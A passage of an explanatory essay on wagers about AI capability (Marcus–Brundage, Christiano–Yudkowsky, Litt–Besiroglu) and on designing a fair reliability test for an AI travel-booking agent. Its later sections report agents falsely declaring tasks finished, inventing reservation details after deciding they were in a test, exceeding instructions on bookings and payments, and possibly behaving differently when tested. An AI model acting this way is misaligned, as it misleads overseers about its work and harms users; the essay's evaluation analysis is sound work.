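Only the proof task specifies a number of attempts, and that was added in a later amendment. The original text said "arbitrary" proofs, which could have included one that relied on hundreds of pages nobody had translated. Marcus and Brundage narrowed the test after Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Davis. They limited it to proofs that use only theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or a few pages away from them, and left the number of pages to be announced. The system must translate 20 papers from different areas without a failure. This rule is demanding because a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass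 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would need a success rate of about 96.6% to have an even chance.

The other amendment says that biographies and obituaries must match the length and quality of obituaries in The New York Times. This makes the required quality clearer but doesn't say how many obituaries a system has to write. The rule against invented cases also doesn't say how many briefs a system has to write. A law firm that files thousands of briefs would want to know how often a false citation gets through, which it can't learn from one clean brief.

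Marcus and Brundage suggest allowing about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work to help a system with each task. Using effort, tools and money to get a system's best performance is called elicitation. The allowance protects Brundage from losing just because no company bothered to build a good obituary writer, for example. But it could also make capability harder to distinguish from reliability. With $1 million, someone could generate a thousand briefs, have software check every citation and submit the best one. The terms don't specify whether the other 999 count as failures.

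It's also doubtful that anyone will run the full tests, because ten tasks at $1 million each would cost far more than the $22,000 at stake. The judges may therefore have to decide whether AI could do a task that nobody has tried in quite that form. Marcus and Brundage's terms explicitly allow this, and give the judges broad discretion and months to consult people and decide.

As of June 2026 the bet's page did not name any judges. Marcus and Brundage have to agree on them, which will get harder as the deadline approaches. If the result depends on whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar, for example, each of them will have a good idea which film critics would rule against him.

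### What the odds reveal

Brundage is staking $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 90.9%.

If Brundage cared only about the money, he should have accepted the bet only if he was at least 91% sure that AI would complete eight tasks. Accepting made sense for Marcus at any probability below that, so even someone who thought Brundage was 90% likely to win could have taken Marcus's side. Marcus and Brundage rightly added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Marcus's views are clearer from his other writing. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

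The 91% doesn't reliably show what Brundage believed either, because both men promised to donate their own stakes whatever happens. Brundage will give $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the winner only chooses where the money goes. Suppose Brundage thinks Marcus's charity would do nine-tenths as much good as his own. Losing would then cost his cause the equivalent of $2,000, and winning would gain it $200. The ratio is still ten to one, but with amounts this small, publicity or a wish to make a point could matter more to him. The bet alone doesn't prove that Brundage was very confident, though he probably was, since he said in 2025 that he roughly expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027".

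### The tasks as of December 2026

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. He later counted this forecast as correct and doubted whether any of the tasks had been solved. Taylor agreed that AI could not do four, but thought it could perhaps pass the reading task. These assessments are now a year old, and the evidence has changed most for mathematics.

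In July 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each, a tiny fraction of the bet's allowance, and published versions of the solutions in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. This suggests the translation task is within reach, although that task requires formalizing other people's papers, 20 times out of 20, rather than one's own results. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. That number is very important for judging reliability, but less so for the discovery task, which a system could pass with one sufficiently important result.

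As with the joint essay's forecast about science, the two sides could disagree about whether AI's 2026 solutions to famous open problems count as scientific discoveries. Marcus could also argue that solving a known problem doesn't shift a paradigm. The bet's terms don't settle either question. This could decide the bet, because Brundage needs at least one of the three tasks that require prize-winning quality (books, screenplays and discoveries) to reach eight.

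The programming task shows the gap between capability and reliability most clearly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the forecast is limited to tasks that would take hours or days. A program of 10,000 lines is well within the range for 50% success. But Marcus and Brundage asked for reliably bug-free code, which is a stricter standard than 90% success, and a non-expert's description may leave out details needed to check the result automatically.

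The evidence on creative writing is thinner and favours Marcus. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, from August 2026, treats an AI-written Pulitzer winner as still hypothetical, in contrast to AI's results in mathematics. In the same month, *hurtling through 2026* reported on whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into ten hours of text adventure as good as the well-regarded game *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a similarly strong visual novel. Two AI models that helped with the scoring both rated this as clearly not yet possible. Neither piece tested a book or a screenplay under the bet's generous allowance.

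The tasks on films, novels, obituaries, video games and legal briefs remain undecided. Models from late 2026 may well be able to do several of them. But with no judges and no agreed number of attempts, Marcus could still ask how often the system fails, even after an impressive demonstration.

### How a list can mislead

The odds in a bet on a list of tasks depend heavily on how many tasks must be completed to decide it. Barnett and Besiroglu lost once two of seven milestones were met, regardless of the other five. If each milestone had a 23% chance, independently of the others, the chance of meeting at least two would be about 50%. Someone who judged each milestone unlikely could therefore still have been wrong to take Barnett's side.

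Brundage has the opposite problem, because he can miss only two tasks. Even if he were certain of the seven tasks that don't require prize-winning quality, he would need about a 55% chance on each of the other three to be 91% sure that AI would complete at least one of them. A reader of the bet thought those three went well beyond AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

Forecasters saw how much the threshold mattered. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed Marcus with an 83% chance of winning. On related questions with a deadline of 2030, forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel and a 90% chance of translating arbitrary proofs. The later deadline explains part of the difference, but a person can be very optimistic about those two tasks and still expect Brundage to lose.

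The result will also say little about any one task. Suppose six tasks are certain and the other four are even chances, independent of one another. Brundage wins if AI manages at least two of the four. There are 16 equally likely combinations, of which one has no successes and four have exactly one, so his chance of winning is

1 − (1 + 4) / 16 = 69%.

Suppose someone hears only that he won the bet and wants to know whether AI can write a bug-free program, one of the four tasks. The probability that it can rises from 50% to 64%, because the program is among the successes in seven of the eleven winning combinations. If he lost, the probability falls to 20%. A law firm or software company interested in one task would learn much more by testing that task directly.

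The four tasks may also depend on one another. If a single advance would make all of them possible, and nothing else would, Brundage's chance falls to 50%, although each task is as likely as before. Anyone inferring his view of a particular task from the odds also has to guess how much the tasks depend on one another.

Bundling suits the question Marcus and Brundage most wanted to settle, which was whether AI is general, because no single task could show that. A list also makes it harder for a company to win the bet for Brundage by training a model on one narrow test. But they could have kept the overall bet and added a separate probability for each task. *hurtling through 2026* does something similar by scoring easier and harder versions of its tasks one at a time. With ten such forecasts from each man, readers could see whether they disagree about whether AI can avoid inventing legal cases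 and writing buggy programs, or only about whether it can write a great screenplay.

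## Bets on mathematics: an Olympiad medal and a research paper

Marcus and Brundage's bet covered ten tasks. In mathematics, two pairs of opponents each bet on a single achievement. One pair bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the other on whether it would write a research paper good enough for a leading journal. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. They had not yet written a qualifying paper when the mathematician who had bet against them conceded in August 2026.

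### Gradual or sudden progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both expect AI to transform the world, but they disagree about how abruptly. *MIRI Conversations*, a summary of their discussions in late 2021, describes Christiano as expecting continuous progress and Yudkowsky as expecting a sharp change around when AI reaches human level. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

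Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because the world Yudkowsky expects can look as smooth as the one Christiano expects until the sharp change comes. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano didn't expect that before AI became dangerous either. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but it was hard to write terms that would pay Yudkowsky before the world was about to end.

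Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems, worth seven points each, over two days. They bet no money. Christiano first thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025, with a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

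Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, explained that a gold medal doesn't always require solving the hardest problems, and that machines were already suited to some of the others, especially in geometry. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought a specialized program might have scored 35 of the 42 points at the 2015 Olympiad without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

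### Whether the 2025 results met the terms

The forecasts referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky rejected that condition because it could disqualify a system that was good enough. He forecast only that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest. They never resolved this difference.

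Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out how he would judge it in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He said he would have given 10% rather than 8% if AI systems could attempt the 2025 problems until December. In the end, the difference didn't matter, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores within days of the exams:

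| Christiano's condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold, with no partial credit | Five of six problems, 35 points | Five of six problems, 35 points |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes | Yes |
| Defensible grading | Three former medallists, who had to agree | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
| No changes after seeing the problems, and no picking the best of many separate attempts | No clear sign of a breach | No clear sign of a breach |

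The last condition is the hardest for outsiders to check. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared an AI company to the leader of a school team. The leader could let six students work together, submit only their best answer, or withdraw quietly if they all failed, and any of these would make the team look better than its members. Tao declined to comment on results whose methods had not been made public beforehand.

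Christiano's rules allowed some of this. An AI could generate many candidate proofs as long as it chose one itself within the time limit, and other companies' failures didn't count against it. He had also promised to give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week. The gold counted under those rules. His forecast about the hardest problem did better, since neither system solved problem 6.

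The choice of problems also helped the AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by the coach Evan Chen, who rated the five problems the systems solved at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. In May, Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. With the usual two hard problems, the same systems might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won the bet.

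Epoch AI therefore saw little evidence of new capability in the medals, but some evidence of reliability. Each system could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Five proofs are a small sample, but this test was more demanding than Alexander and Vitor's bet, which allowed ten attempts at each picture.

### How far one medal should move an observer

When two people give different probabilities to an event and it happens, the odds between them change by the ratio of those probabilities:

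new odds = old odds × P(gold | Yudkowsky's view) / P(gold | Christiano's view).

Here the ratio is 16/8, or 2. Someone who thought the two men equally likely to be right should now be 67% confident in Yudkowsky. Someone who was 90% confident in Christiano should still be 82% confident in him. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, which would have raised the first person's confidence in him only from 50% to 52%.

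Christiano measured this in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit from a gold medal and to lose about 0.13 bits otherwise. Even if 16% was exactly right, his expected gain was therefore only

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits.

Gaining one bit of evidence would take, on average, about twenty independent bets like this one. Both men thought gold was unlikely, so neither was risking much credibility. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could gain more credit by giving a higher probability in advance. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, a gold medal would have multiplied the odds in his favour by five. Yudkowsky also gave no probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano's more successful forecast gained him no credit against Yudkowsky.

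Even a factor of two is probably too much. It would be right only if the forecasts followed from the two men's theories about AI, but each had spent only a few hours on the question. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the theories imply gold probabilities of 16% and 8%, and a 90% chance that both imply 12%. The probabilities are then 12.4% and 11.6%, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.07. One reader proposed a factor of about 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell observers to double the odds.

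### What the medal changed

Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind somewhat less if the AI failed on the hardest problems, as it later did.

But he didn't think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people are investing. Companies had spent little on theorem proving, so a jump there was compatible with his theory. He stated this reasonable reservation more than three years before he lost the bet.

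The market could resolve once either man acknowledged the result, and Christiano did. In his comment before the contest, he had written that progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought he had overestimated how difficult tasks were in a field he knew well. Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with, so the bet was more likely to involve an error of that kind.

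By then the connection to the original dispute was hard to see. One reader of Christiano's post complained that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a commenter counted the Olympiad as a loss for Christiano but still considered his overall record somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. The same commenter reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. If that is accurate, Christiano has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's view, but the commenter didn't say the medal was the reason.

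### A paper for the *Annals*

Litt and Besiroglu's bet more closely matched their disagreement. In March 2025, Litt joked on social media that AI would soon smell flowers better than people, and then be the flower. In the discussion that followed, he said that AI would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades, and Besiroglu expected it sooner.

Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750 that AI could write papers of the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by 2030. At those stakes, Besiroglu's break-even probability was 25%. Litt expected AI to be involved in such a paper by then, but thought it "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

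They agreed that Litt would judge the result, although he was one of the bettors. The terms also vary between Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, Litt's blog post "Mathematics in the Library of Babel", which Marginal Revolution quoted, and his interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (2026):

| | Besiroglu's market, 2025 | Litt's post, February 2026 (as quoted) | Litt's interview, August 2026 |
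|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Number theory | Not stated | Number theory |
| Standard | Papers in the *Annals* in 2025 | The "best few papers published in 2025" | Papers in the *Annals* in 2025 |
| Cost | Up to $100,000 of computing per paper | Comparable to human experts | Not stated |
| Human help | No detailed mathematical guidance | None ("autonomously") | None ("autonomously") |
| Deadline | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |

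Some of these differences could have decided the bet. One trader counted about 40 *Annals* papers a year, so the "best few" papers of 2025 would be a higher standard than an ordinary *Annals* paper. A brilliant paper in geometry would fail under two versions of the terms and might pass under the third.

Litt explained in comments on the market that he meant the bet as a proxy for whether the best models were better than top mathematicians at research. The $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs a top mathematician to produce such a paper. He therefore wanted AI to be able to do so repeatedly. But he thought something like an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, should count even if it happened only once.

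He was unsure how to rule if models wrote excellent papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He intended to give Besiroglu the win if the result was unclear. That promise mattered because Besiroglu had nobody to appeal to.

### How Litt changed his mind

Litt was impressed by the Olympiad results but thought they showed little about research. Willison (2025) quoted him asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answering "Obviously not." Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought AI might lack the consistency and long-term planning that such research requires. Later, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he compared the open problems AI had solved by then to easy or medium Olympiad problems.

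Litt changed his mind in early 2026. In an exercise called First Proof, AI systems at least partially solved as many as eight of ten problems, which he told Scientific American was better than he had expected (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). In his February post he wrote of the bet, "I now expect to lose". He had been moving his dates forward for a year, but now thought he had also misjudged the models that already existed. He still wasn't sure that they could do the less rigorous parts of research, such as finding a useful analogy between two fields.

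The results became more impressive over the next six months. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Algorithmic Bridge reported this as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended without hesitation that the *Annals of Mathematics* accept the paper if a human had submitted it.

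In July a model from Anthropic found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a function's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the function. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the counterexample's formulas, which fit in a social media post. Their determinant is always −2, but they send both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so no function can undo them. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

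On 1 August OpenAI published its solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Litt conceded within days. He told Be Giant that the bet's condition "still has not happened", but that he expected it to happen very soon.

Litt said he had made two mistakes, one of them about timing. The models already knew far more mathematics than any person, but he had thought they lacked other abilities that research requires. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths could make up for them.

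He also wrongly imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He still thinks that the models' best work covers "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", and that they lack many human skills. In 2025 he considered uneven abilities in his comments on the market, but only as a problem for the judge. By August 2026 they were central to his description of AI.

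### How close AI came to the literal terms

None of these results clearly met the terms by the time Litt conceded. Gowers's remark suggests that the May paper reached the required quality, but it was about geometry. The Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, and a mathematician had suggested the problem to an Anthropic employee, who put it to the model. Choosing a problem may not count as detailed guidance, but a single counterexample doesn't show that a model can write such papers repeatedly.

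The cost limit probably isn't an obstacle. By Willison's account, OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten solutions, not counting any failures. A trader on Besiroglu's market asked whether the $100,000 had to cover failed attempts. Even if it does, at $2,000 an attempt, the average cost per success stays within the limit as long as at least one attempt in fifty succeeds. OpenAI could have failed on 490 other problems and still met the budget, provided the ten solutions were good enough for the *Annals*.

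Under Litt's exception for the Riemann hypothesis, an AI that proves the hypothesis autonomously doesn't need to succeed repeatedly. If mathematicians guide the AI, the terms still require it to write *Annals*-quality papers in number theory by itself.

### A public criterion and a personal judgement

The Olympiad had a published threshold and experienced graders, so people could agree on the score without trusting either forecaster. But the medal was only weak evidence about whether AI progress will be sudden. Christiano had said he would keep most of his theory if he lost the bet, and he could reasonably do so.

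The *Annals* bet had much vaguer terms, and one of the bettors, Litt, was the judge, but it clearly changed his mind. He was judging the same thing he had been sceptical about, whether AI could do research he would admire, so once he was convinced, he could not defend his old view by saying that the test didn't settle the larger question.

The terms only partly explain the difference. Litt saw AI solve one open problem after another, while Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about the speed of a transformation that had not yet happened. A medal in 2025 would have been weak evidence about that speed, however carefully they had written the rules.

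Letting Litt judge the bet also worked only because he was willing to rule against himself, more than three years before the deadline. A more stubborn judge could have insisted on a paper in the right branch of number theory, and Besiroglu would have had no independent standard to appeal to. For people who don't trust each other that much, a computer-checked proof of a problem named in advance would leave less to argue about, although it wouldn't show whether the result was important enough for the *Annals*.

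## How to write a reliability test that both sides would accept

Litt could judge his own bet because Besiroglu trusted him. People who trust each other less have to put more of the terms in writing. A single success can't show that a system is reliable, so a claim about reliability also needs more terms than a claim about one achievement.

Suppose a company is thinking of replacing its travel agency with an AI agent. Nadia, who runs the offices, says that the agent can be trusted to book travel. Tom, who approves expenses, doubts it. If either of them wrote the test alone, they could probably get the result they expected. Nadia could choose simple return flights and forgive small mistakes, while Tom could choose trips that would confuse an experienced clerk. A contract that both could sign might look like this:

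| Question | Nadia's preference | Tom's preference | Rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does "trusted" mean? | Usually gets it right | Never makes a serious mistake | Serious failures on fewer than 1% of trips, with nobody checking |
| Which trips? | Ordinary return flights | The hardest ones he can find | A random draw from last year's requests, with new dates; Tom's hard cases get a separate score |
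| How many? | A few dozen | Thousands, all perfect | 473 over three months, with at most one serious failure |
| What is a serious failure? | A useless ticket | Any departure from the request | Wrong person, date or city; a charge nobody approved; a false report that a trip is booked |
| What about minor failures? | Ignore them | Count them like the rest | Putting them right may cost at most $5 a trip on average |
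| Which agent? | The best model with any tools | Whatever the company can buy most cheaply | The exact model, tools and budget the company will use, fixed after Nadia has had a month to set them up |
| How much human help? | As much as it needs | None | Two questions to the traveller; handing a trip back to staff is a minor failure |
| Who judges? | Software | The expenses team | Software checks the records, and two outsiders grade the rest without knowing whether the agent or the old agency made the booking |
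| What if the test breaks? | Drop the trip | Count it as a failure | An arbiter decides without seeing the result, and any correction applies to every trip |

The 1% limit is based on the assumption that the old agency gets about one trip in a hundred badly wrong. It would be too strict if a clerk had to approve every booking. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents that do more on their own.

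### What counts as a failure

It is easy to define success badly, as one existing test of airline agents shows. The τ-bench benchmark checks whether the reservations database is in the right final state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains a required piece of text. But the agent should sometimes refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks.

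*AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses 50 airline cases converted from the benchmark and still scores agents on them mainly by the final record. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but its judgment doesn't affect the score, partly so that results stay comparable with the original.

An agent can also pass because the test stops too soon. In a case from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an agent correctly refused three requests to change a reservation, and the customer then confirmed a new booking for $186. The session ended before the agent made the booking, so the database was unchanged and the agent passed. In a similar case, the agent never made a $771 booking that the customer had confirmed, and a customer in that position would believe he had a ticket.

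Tom can take most of his list of serious failures from mistakes that researchers have already recorded. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator often chose a date one day off, such as 14 May for 15 May. Logs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) show one agent booking business class against instructions and another charging the wrong credit card and being unable to reverse the payment. In *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, the researchers examined 26 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In seven, the agent did everything except press the final button to submit or confirm.

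False reports of success belong on the list because people may not notice them in time. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair faulty computer services. In 756 of 1,948 failures, the agent declared that it had finished while the service was still outside its limits. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that when an agent broke an airline's policy, no error message marked the run, so a company wouldn't know to retry the booking.

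Nadia and Tom also have to decide how much worse a ticket to the wrong city is than a seat in the wrong row. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on severity, and calculate

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of trips scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a serious one on 1% of trips. Tom would much rather have the first agent, so he should insist on a separate limit for serious failures. The $5 limit on minor failures stops the agent from passing the test by handing every difficult trip back to staff. If a returned trip costs $40 of a clerk's time, the agent can return at most one trip in eight.

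### Setting up the agent and grading it

Nadia could fairly complain if the company tested a badly configured agent. In *Incident-Arena*, the two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, and problems with the provider's service held back Muse Spark 1.3. A different time limit or provider might have changed their scores. The contract therefore gives Nadia a month for elicitation. To protect Tom, it doesn't let her change anything after that. If the company later switches to another model, it needs another test, even if the supplier calls the new model an improvement.

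Asking a human for help is sometimes a sign of good judgement. *LPS-Bench* (2026) describes two agents that received a booking request with important details missing. One chose a group of attendees and paid with a method nobody had confirmed, while the other stopped to ask about the group, the payment and the date. Tom shouldn't penalize the second agent for asking, though he can reasonably object if an agent asks ten questions about the same trip.

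The employees who made the original requests should answer these questions themselves. Researchers often have a language model play the customer, but the model can invent details. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this happened in about 5% of one group's runs. Most of those conversations recovered after a few turns, but 5% is a lot of noise in a test of whether an agent fails 1% of the time.

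Software that grades the results can be wrong too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found three errors in a public leaderboard of airline agents. The leaderboard's maintainers, who are among the leading advocates of rigorous testing, reproduced the errors and added disclosures within five weeks. An announced correction can also change the outcome. Regrading another airline benchmark moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If Nadia and Tom had bet on whether that model would finish in the top five, the winner would have depended on whether they checked before or after the regrading.

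They should therefore keep complete records of every trip, so that the arbiter can regrade all of them with corrected software. Without a rule about corrections, Nadia would look for mistakes only in the grading of failures, and Tom only in the grading of successes, which could bias the result even if both were honest. If an airline's website is down and a human clerk couldn't have booked the trip either, the arbiter should replace that trip with the next one on a reserve list. If more than 5% of the trips turn out to be faulty, they should start again. That limit is strict compared with the error rate in the original τ-bench airline tasks, almost half of which contained errors.

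### Whether the test measures the job

A well-run test can still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how common this risk is in language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

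Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

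These figures depend on judgement, and two reviewers who independently read 46 of the articles agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences. But a newer survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), describes similar problems. It cites a European Commission review that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor construct validity and incentives to game the tests. It also points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to cover.

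Nadia and Tom have an easier job than someone who wants to measure reasoning, because their claim is about one kind of work at one company. A random sample of last year's trips will include roughly the right share of cancelled meetings and unusual airports, but it won't cover new kinds of trip. If the company opens an office in Brazil, the result will be weak evidence about bookings there.

A model may also do well because its training data contained the test. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals, which suggests that some models had seen the originals. Developers can also overfit to a well-known benchmark without copying any of its questions, by keeping the methods that raise scores on it.

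Bean and colleagues recommend checking for contamination and keeping some questions secret. The company's past requests are unlikely to be public, and new dates make an old answer less useful. But Nadia could contaminate the test herself by tuning the agent on the same trips, so she should tune it on different ones while the arbiter keeps the test trips secret.

### Why 473 trips

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake with probability p on every trip, independently of the others. It then gets through n trips without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

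(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to calculate that showing a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs.

With no failures, 300 trips support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. Stricter limits soon require an impractical number of trials. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

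An upper bound doesn't say which rate is most likely. For that, Nadia and Tom can compare how well two rates predict the result. Suppose Nadia thinks the agent fails on 0.1% of trips and Tom thinks it fails on 1%. After 300 trips without a failure, the ratio in Nadia's favour is

(0.999 / 0.99)³⁰⁰ ≈ 15.

A single failure in 300 reduces this to

(0.001 × 0.999²⁹⁹) / (0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁹) ≈ 1.5.

One mistake would wipe out nearly all of the evidence for Nadia's rate, because a mistake on any given trip is ten times as likely under Tom's rate as under hers. Two mistakes would favour Tom's rate by about 7 to 1. If Tom began by thinking his rate was nine times as likely as Nadia's, the clean result should leave him only about 63% confident in hers.

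Requiring 300 perfect trips would therefore be hard on Nadia. Even if she is right that the agent makes a serious mistake on only 0.1% of trips, it has a 26% chance of making at least one and failing the test. If Tom is right that the rate is 1%, it has a 5% chance of passing. Extending the test to 473 trips and allowing one mistake would be fairer to Nadia without increasing Tom's risk. The agent's chance of passing would rise to 92% if she is right and stay at 5% if he is.

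They have to choose this plan before they start. If they agreed on 300 perfect trips but let Nadia extend the test to 473 after a single failure, Tom's 1% agent would have about a 7.5% chance of passing, because it could pass with either no failures in 300 trips or one in 473.

### How the calculation can go wrong

The arithmetic assumes the trips are independent. Repeating one booking 300 times would mostly show whether the agent can make that booking. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed 5 to 30 attempts per task. None of these numbers can serve directly as n in the formula. A reported 0% without the number of trials is even less informative, since it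 could mean none in ten, or four in a thousand rounded down.

A standard approximation shows how much repetition can cost. If a test runs each task m times and the correlation between runs of the same task is r, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent trials. Sixty trips attempted five times each make 300 runs, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 100. The upper bound after a clean result is then 3% instead of 1%. Repeated runs are still the right way to measure whether an agent behaves consistently. For rare failures, Nadia and Tom learn more from 473 different trips, which is also closer to how the company will use the agent.

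Different trips can also fail for the same reason. If an airline redesigns its website, the agent may get every booking with that airline wrong for a week. Spreading the test over three months makes it more likely to include such a week, but the test can still miss a rare problem that affects hundreds of bookings at once.

How the trips are sampled matters just as much. Suppose 5% of the company's trips involve several cities and the agent gets half of those wrong. Its failure rate is then at least 2.5%, but it could get a perfect score on a test made up only of return flights. A random sample of 473 trips would include about 24 multi-city trips, so the agent would almost certainly fail the test.

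More trials don't help if the agent behaves differently during a test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an agent couldn't open a flight-booking site. It reasoned that it was in a "demo/test environment", made up the details of a reservation and decided to add the flights to the user's calendar. It might have acted more responsibly on a real site, so the test may have made it look less reliable than it was. An agent could also be more careful when it suspects a test, and then the company would find it less reliable in use than in the test. Nadia and Tom can reduce this problem by having the agent make real, refundable bookings and mixing the test requests with ordinary ones.

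*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical bounds for agents that might carry out dangerous multi-step tasks. It warns against treating these bounds as unconditional safety claims, because audits don't test the assumptions behind them. For the same reason, Tom could accept the result of the travel test and still ask the company to keep checking a random sample of bookings.

### A wager on computer-checked proofs

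In September 2026 a researcher in software verification and a programmer who works on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, made a much narrower bet about reliability. The researcher bet $256 that an AI-generated proof with a hidden flaw would get past Lean's checks and fool experts for at least two days. The loser will pay a charity that the winner chooses. They mention only one sum, so the odds seem to be even, and each side would break even at a probability of 50%.

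For the researcher to win, all of this has to happen:

- Within a year of the announcement, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof.
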